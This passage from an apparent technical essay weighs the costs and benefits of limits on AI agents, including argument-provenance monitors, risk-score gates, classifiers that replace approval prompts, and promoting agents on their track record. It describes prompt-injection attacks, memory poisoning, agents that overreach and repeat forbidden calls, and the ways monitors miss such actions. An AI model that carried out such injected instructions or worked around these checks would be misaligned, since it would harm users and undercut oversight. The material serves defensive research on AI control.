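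Some jobs need scripts. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which runs scripts in a language that has no access to the system by default. A script can reach the system only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a Cedar policy when the script calls it. Enforcing the limits therefore doesn't require predicting what the script will do. However, existing scripts need rewriting, and Cedar evaluates each operation separately, so a script could still make ten permitted cuts in a row.

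Tether accepts ordinary programs because it observes their effects in a disposable copy, but it can't copy another company's servers. If an agent told a cloud provider to delete a storage volume, as in the PocketOS incident, Tether would classify the request only as data sent to the provider, one of its eleven kinds of action. Tether could block the provider's address, but a task that needs the provider would still require a narrow tool or a token with limited permissions.

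### Permitted values from a bad source

Suppose an attacker gets a line into the shop's logs saying that the sale is over and checkout should return to 4 replicas. The agent reads it at the busiest hour and proposes `scale(checkout, production, 4)`. The agent has permission to scale checkout, and 4 is within the approved range, but the attacker chose that number.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduces PACT, a monitor that checks where each argument in a tool call came from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence the address. A rule applied to the whole call either blocks the legitimate email or lets the page redirect it.

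PACT gives each argument a role. Recipients and file paths are targets, for example, and the text of a message is content. It also ranks sources by trust:

trusted constants > the user > tool results > external content

When the agent combines values, the result gets the lowest trust among them and keeps a record of all their origins. Before a call runs, PACT checks every argument v:

trust(v) ≥ minimum for its role, and origins(v) ∩ forbidden origins = ∅

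The second condition stops an attacker's value from becoming acceptable by passing through a harmless tool. If one tool summarises a web page and another uses the summary, the record still lists the page as a source.

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct roles and origins. PACT stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. They then had software infer the roles and origins, and ran PACT on the AgentDojo benchmark. The table compares PACT with CaMeL, a defence that keeps the agent's planning separate from untrusted content, on what the paper calls the three strongest models. Both defences stopped all the attacks.

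| Model | Attacks stopped, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 96.3% | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.3% | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.9% | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

For two other models, the paper's text gives PACT's security as 96.3%, while its table gives 100%.

PACT clearly preserves more useful work than CaMeL. Its benefit over no defence is harder to judge, because the benchmark has only 27 attacks and most of them failed even without a defence. PACT stopped one more attack on each Qwen model and three more on GPT-4o-mini, but the agents completed 8, 4 and 13 fewer of the 97 harmless tasks. Even with all 27 attacks stopped, PACT's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

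The weak point is working out where a value came from. On 20 real tools, the software identified an argument's origin correctly 77.4% of the time, compared with 87.1% for its role. It treats doubtful values as untrusted, so many mistakes only block legitimate work. Mistakes are dangerous when they give a tool's output too much trust or consistently mislabel roles. In a separate test, labelling every target as content cut security from 100% to 40%.

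Numbers would be especially hard for the shop to trace. An email address usually appears word for word in its source, but an agent that decides on 12 replicas may have calculated that number from several traffic measurements. If PACT can't trace the 12, it has to refuse a sensible change or rely on a language model's guess about where the number came from. A tool that calculates the number directly from the shop's own measurements would be easier to check.

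The same approach could catch some cases where an agent guesses which item to act on. If the user has to supply the name of a branch to delete, an agent told to delete "the old one" can't fill in a name it found in a list. It would have to ask for the name, even when the user's description fits only one branch.

PACT doesn't check whether permitted content is harmful, so a web page could still put false claims into the boss's summary. It also doesn't stop an attacker from persuading the agent to call a dangerous tool whose arguments all come from trusted sources. If the shop had a `restart_all()` tool with no arguments, PACT would have nothing to trace, so the shop would have to put it in a zone that requires approval.

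## What the limits cost in autonomy and how they are widened

Every limit that stops harmful actions also stops some useful ones, and a limit that sends actions to a person for review takes that person's time. An operator has to decide how many useful actions to lose, how much review time to accept, and when an agent has performed well enough to be given wider limits.

### What each layer of checks adds

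Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a gate's checks by switching them on one at a time. They generated 2,000 synthetic requests: 1,093 attacks of eight kinds, 555 legitimate requests that the gate should allow, and 352 harmless requests that it should still refuse because the requester lacked permission. Each request was a record with fields such as the requester's role, the tool and the sensitivity of the data, and the experiment did not use a language model.

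| Checks switched on | Attacks stopped | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role | 67.43% | 0% |
| The same, plus tenant binding | 72.28% | 0% |
| The same, plus trust and risk rules | 74.57% | 4.68% |
| The same, plus cryptographic checks | 75.30% | 4.68% |

Tenants are customers whose data share a system. Tenant binding limits each request to the data of the tenant it came from. The trust and risk rules refuse a request passed on by another agent if its trust score is too low, and refuse any request whose overall risk score is too high.

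Tenant binding stopped 53 attacks that roles alone did not, and it caused no false denials. The trust and risk rules stopped another 25 but wrongly refused 26 legitimate requests. When Ali and colleagues repeated the test on ten sets of requests, the trust and risk rules added 2.3 percentage points on average, for a false-denial rate of about 4%.

Rules therefore restrict an agent's autonomy least when they depend on a fact software can read without judgement, such as whose data a request touches. The online shop's closest equivalent is the rule that separates staging from production. Scores that estimate how suspicious a request looks restrict autonomy more, because legitimate requests can look suspicious too.

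The cryptographic checks stopped only eight more attacks, but no other layer could have caught them. The requests had a suitable role, tool and tenant but used forged or borrowed credentials.

Ali and colleagues designed both the attacks and the rules, so the percentages depend on their choices. For example, every configuration stopped all the privilege escalation attacks because each one requested a tool that the role didn't include. Attacks that work through content were much more successful. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes, succeeded 57.9% of the time with every layer switched on.

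The researchers also built a gateway for the AgentDojo benchmark with two rules. An agent may send things only to destinations the user named or that appear in the organisation's directory, and it may take a risky action, such as a deletion, only if the user's request contains a matching word. When they replayed the benchmark's own lists of correct calls and attack calls, the gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks and allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 tasks.

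In five of the six tasks the limit would have spoiled, the user asked the agent to invite someone whose email address was on a web page but not in the request or the directory. The limit would have blocked those invitations, but a replay can't show how a live agent would respond to being blocked.

### When a stricter setting pays

The risk rule in this study has a dial. The gate gives each request a score from 0 to 100:

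R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100 × (1 − trust)

It refuses any request that scores above a threshold τ. Lowering τ makes the gate stricter:

| Threshold τ | Attacks stopped | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.65% | 3.60% |
| 75 | 74.57% | 4.68% |
| 60 | 82.98% | 18.56% |
| 50 | 91.67% | 37.66% |
| 40 | 97.99% | 62.16% |
| 25 | 99.91% | 89.91% |

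Ali and colleagues used 75. Using 50 instead would stop about two thirds of the attacks that get through at 75, but the gate would then refuse more than a third of legitimate requests.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let H be the cost of a harmful action that gets through, F the cost of a false denial, and r the number of legitimate requests for each harmful one. If the stricter setting stops an extra share ΔP of harmful requests and refuses an extra share ΔD of legitimate ones, it pays only if

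H × ΔP > F × r × ΔD, which means H / F > r × ΔD / ΔP

Going from 75 to 50 gives ΔP = 0.9167 − 0.7457 = 0.1710 and ΔD = 0.3766 − 0.0468 = 0.3298. With 1,000 legitimate requests per harmful one, the right-hand side is 1,000 × 0.3298 / 0.1710, or about 1,900. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than about 1,900 times as bad as a false denial.

Ali and colleagues give a very different figure for the smaller step from 75 to 60. They say it is worthwhile if a successful attack is more than about 0.84 times as harmful as a false denial. That figure is based on their test set, which has about two attacks for every legitimate request. With 1,000 legitimate requests per attack, a successful attack would have to be about 1,650 times as harmful as a false denial to justify the same step. An operator who copied the 0.84 figure would set the gate far too strictly.

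If an engineer at the shop needs two minutes to sort out each false denial, 1,900 of them take about 63 hours. Losing the production database would cost the shop far more than those hours, so a very strict setting makes sense for anything that could delete it. Running four unnecessary replicas for an afternoon costs much less, so the same setting would be wasteful for scaling. Ali and colleagues likewise suggest stricter thresholds for tools that change things than for tools that only read.

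The calculation is only a guide. Few operators know r, and for a reliable agent without attackers it could be far above 1,000. The harm from a false denial also varies, because engineers who see a third of good requests refused will probably look for a way around the gate. However, the user-risk part of the score was random in this test, so a score with better information should separate good requests from bad ones with fewer errors.

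### What refusals do to working agents

A synthetic request disappears when the gate refuses it, but a live agent can correct its call, repeat it or give up. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured this with a gate whose rules are written in Lean. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service jobs in retail, air travel and telecoms with simulated customers. Each model attempted 278 jobs under each of three conditions:

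| | No gate | Gate, bare refusal | Gate, explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions the agent later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

An explained refusal gives the agent the rule that blocked its call and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange, while a bare refusal indicates only that the call did not run.

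The fall of 3.8 percentage points with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the fall of 1.8 points with explained refusals could easily be (p = 0.21). The direct comparison between the two kinds of refusal is also inconclusive (p = 0.13), but explanations clearly reduced pointless repetition. Qwen3.5-2B tried each forbidden action about 1.9 times on average with bare refusals and 1.4 times with explained ones.

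Without the gate, the models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the 1,390 jobs, and with it they carried out none. If the 1.8-point fall is real, it amounts to about 25 jobs, or roughly one lost for each job in which the gate prevents a violation. This is a much better trade-off than tightening the risk threshold, mainly because these rules check definite facts, such as whether an order belongs to the customer.

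The gate's effect on job completion varied widely between models. When the gate explained its refusals, Qwen3.5-2B's completion rate was 4.4 points higher than without a gate, while Qwen3.8-27B's was 6.5 points lower. Each job ran only once per condition, so some of this variation is noise.

A second test shows how much harmless work a badly drawn zone can block. Sankar and colleagues ran agents on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with permission to read but not to change anything. The restriction cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely need changes, the agents completed about 75% of them with or without the restriction, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

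LeanGuard can also look for a repair, a small edit that would make a refused call acceptable. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend 70 more, the repair is to spend 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. This resembles clipping, but an edit counts as a repair only if it meets a separate rule for preserving what the user wanted. In recorded runs, the search found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by bad argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs changed a refund to go to the original payment method. The search ran after the runs had ended, so no agent received a repair, and the effect on completed jobs is unknown.

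*Sapien*, published by researchers at Google in October 2026, takes a different approach to rules. A language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything from outside. The policy sets out which sequences of calls the agent may make. The Google team tested it on AgentDojo's short tasks and on Toolathlon, whose tasks often take dozens of steps:

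| | Toolathlon | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per task | 2.16 | 0.14 |
| Recovery after a refusal | 84% resolved within one retry | 31% followed by an allowed call |
| Average time per task, no policy | 548 seconds | 12–62 seconds |
| Average time per task, Sapien | 679 seconds | 66–144 seconds |

The Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the AgentDojo figures cover four models.

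Refusals were much rarer on AgentDojo but more likely to make a task fail. An agent can usually find another way to finish a long task, but AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the refused call was usually the change the user had asked for. Of the 20 tasks with a refusal, 11 failed. An operator who only counts refusals would miss this, so the log should also record whether the task succeeded afterwards.

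With Sapien, agents completed only 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 4 to 13 fewer under PACT. The added time comes mostly from writing the policy, which took 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. A check without a language model took less than a millisecond. The shop's agent has standing rules, so it would avoid most of this delay.

### Approvals and attention

Zones that require approval depend on the approver paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

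Most commands are safe, and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Two comparisons provide stronger evidence of it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a request calls for thought. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

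The testers had none of their own work at stake, and people may pay closer attention when they do. Still, if attention falls by two thirds over a session, each unnecessary prompt makes people review the necessary ones less carefully.

Users who tire of the limits also remove them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, so they permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

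*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a person in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening.

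Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some had to approve each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

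The group with its own rules saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved the actions when the prompts came. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't show which feature caused the difference. For the shop, it suggests that "approval" is a poor default for actions that nobody wants to think about. Engineers should label as many of these as they can "free" or "never".

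Anthropic's response to approval fatigue was to replace most prompts with auto mode, the automatic reviewer that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether:

1. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do commands covered by narrow rules that the user has written. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review them through version control.
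3. A classifier, which is a language model that judges each action, checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage rechecks the blocked actions, which lowers the figure to 0.4%. If the shop's agent made 500 calls a day, that would mean about two wrong refusals instead of hundreds of prompts.

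The drawback is that the full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly let through.

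Anthropic sells the product and ran this comparison itself, but it says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The shop could therefore let software decide routine matters and reserve its engineers' attention for a few production releases a day.

People should also be able to give better answers to those few requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an engineer rejects version 2.4.1 because of a bug, the agent may propose 2.4.2. If the engineer rejects it because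 nobody releases on a Friday, the agent should wait until Monday.

### Do limits help or hinder delegation?

Many developers reduce the risks of AI agents by giving them less agency. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agent products. Fifteen had restricted how far an agent could adapt, for instance by prescribing its steps or the form of its answers. Eight had restricted its tools or environment, seven had added human confirmation or similar limits on its autonomy, and five had given it easier goals. One team had replaced an adaptive agent with a predefined workflow.

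Twelve of the 35 developers described a trade-off between performance and reducing risk, and 22 mentioned extra engineering work. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." All 35 worked for one company and had experience addressing these risks, so the counts don't represent the industry.

The opposing argument is that people delegate more when they can rely on the limits. *Sapien* offers some support by comparing its own policies with simple lists of permitted tools. A list must allow a tool completely or not at all, so the model that wrote the lists often withheld sensitive tools. In one case, a user asked the agent to complete the tasks in an email, one of which required a reply. The agent failed under the simple list, which excluded sending email because it could leak data. Sapien's policy allowed the agent to send email, but only to the person who had sent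 the tasks. Across the full set of Toolathlon tasks, agents completed more work under Sapien's more specific policies than under the simple lists.

Likewise, if the shop could only grant or withhold the `scale` tool, a cautious engineer might withhold it. With a range of 4 to 20, the engineer can let the agent use the tool at three in the morning. Google's cooling system similarly took direct control of data centres within a deliberately narrow operating range.

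*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme restriction. Its system observes an agent carrying out a recurring computer task, then turns the procedure into a program that makes the same decisions in the same order each time. The program calls a model only for details that vary, such as a button's position on the screen.

On 361 ordinary desktop tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the fixed procedures succeeded in all three runs for 50.4% of tasks, compared with 34.6% for the free agent. With Claude Opus 5, the figures were 72.0% and 68.4%. Across all the main tests, the fixed procedures cost 15 to 217 times less per run.

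On much longer tasks, which take a skilled person more than an hour on average, the result reversed. The fixed procedures succeeded in all three attempts on 16.8% of tasks, and the free agent did so on 22.4%. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to mistakes in turning long runs into programs, so it doesn't measure the effect of restriction alone. But it fits the failures in *Sapien*, where the rules sometimes made false assumptions about the job. One policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" for a hotel listed in the database as "London Luxury". The Google team also warns that a task can fail when a broken tool requires a workaround that the policy's writer didn't foresee.

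This is the most serious objection to fixed limits. An ordinary script can handle foreseen situations, so an agent adds value mostly in unforeseen ones, such as the interference in the radio zone. But nobody has tested the actions the agent would choose in those situations.

The objection is weaker for jobs like the shop's, in which most work is repetitive and the agent can read and propose changes freely. If checkout fails because a payment company has changed its security certificates, the agent can still find the cause and draft a fix, even if installing it needs approval. Waiting for an engineer delays the fix by minutes, but the agent has already done the diagnosis, which is often the slow part. The same limits would remove most of the usefulness of an agent whose whole job is to improvise, such as one that repairs unfamiliar systems overnight.

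### Widening limits on evidence

People often widen limits because they are tired of approval prompts, as the broad rules in Claude Code show. A better reason is evidence that both the agent and the system it changes can handle wider limits.

Engineers can gather evidence for widening a limit by logging the wider rule's verdicts without enforcing them, as when testing new rules for errors. Suppose the shop has upgraded its database and tries out a limit of 24 replicas for checkout this way. After a month, the log might show that the agent asked for more than 20 replicas 31 times, and that the new limit would have allowed 28 of those requests. The engineers would then know that the agent would use the extra room. They would still need a load test to find out whether checkout works with 24 replicas, because none of those requests ran.

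Requests in the log can also come from an attacker. In Ali and colleagues' AgentDojo test, adding the missing addresses to the directory would fix the refused invitations, but an agent under an attacker's control could read the reason for a refusal and ask someone to add the attacker's address. Repeated requests should therefore prompt a review rather than automatically widen a limit.

Operators can also calibrate limits on successful runs. Ali and colleagues recommend setting the weights and threshold of a risk score from an operator's logged decisions, separately for each class of tool. For example, the shop could score several thousand calls from successful jobs and choose a threshold that 99% of them pass. It could then expect to refuse about 1% of similar legitimate calls.

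That procedure controls false denials but doesn't measure how many harmful calls pass. Suh and colleagues show why both matter. Before each step that changes something, their system asks a model whether the step should run now, and blocks it if the model's probability of "no" reaches a threshold set on a calibration set. They tried two models at a threshold of 0.78:

| Checking model | Correct runs with a wrong block | Harmful or mistimed steps let through |
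|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 |

The 24 steps came from correct procedures that the researchers started in the wrong circumstances, for example with an unexpected window open. An operator who looked only at successful runs would choose the first model, even though it is a much weaker guard. The difference between the models is large, though it is based on a small sample of bad steps.

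Successful runs also omit rare but legitimate actions. A year of runs may contain no emergency rollback, and a limit fitted to that year could block the first one. Engineers need to add such actions by hand and test them.

The third method is promotion by track record, in which an agent gains freedom one step at a time. For releases, the shop might use these steps:

1. The agent proposes releases, and engineers carry them out.
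2. The agent carries out releases that an engineer has approved.
3. The agent may give a tested version to 5% of customers without approval, but needs approval to go further.
4. The agent may complete routine releases, while changes to the database still need approval.

Anthropic widened auto mode in a similar way. It first offered the mode as an option and used it as the default inside the company. It also had outsiders attack the mode. In one pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied successful attacks that Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for individual and team plans, and gave administrators at larger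 companies more time to review the change.

The record should count outcomes rather than approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. If engineers approved 300 releases without reading them, those approvals are weak evidence about the agent. It is more informative to count the releases that caused errors, needed a rollback or touched something they shouldn't have.

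### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure, the runs are independent, and each has the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs, p is about 1%. Lower rates take far more evidence:

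| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one run fails, the shop would need more runs, 473 in total, to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

If the agent makes ten releases a day, it can complete 300 in a month. But at that pace, a 1% failure rate would mean a bad release every ten days, which may be acceptable for a trial on 5% of customers but not for a full release. If the shop restructures its database once a month, 300 runs would take 25 years. Track records therefore suit frequent actions whose failures do little damage and can be reversed. For rare, destructive actions, the shop has to rely on tests, approvals and prohibitions.

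The shop must also count every run. If it restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent after 300 clean runs in a row, a poor agent will eventually qualify. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time would qualify after an average of about 6,100 runs, including about 90 failures.

The assumption of independence often fails too. If the agent scales checkout 300 times in one quiet week, all those runs share the same software, database and traffic pattern. They provide little evidence about the day of a big sale, and none about running 24 replicas if the gate never allowed more than 20. Supervised runs can also mislead, because an engineer may have stopped the agent's worst proposals. The record should therefore count those proposals as failures, even though no harm followed.

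A new model, a major change to the shop's software or an additional tool makes the agent's old record less relevant. The shop can then move the agent back one step and let it requalify for the wider zone. The shop should also decide in advance what else will cause a demotion, such as one unauthorised release or a sudden rise in refusals, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.
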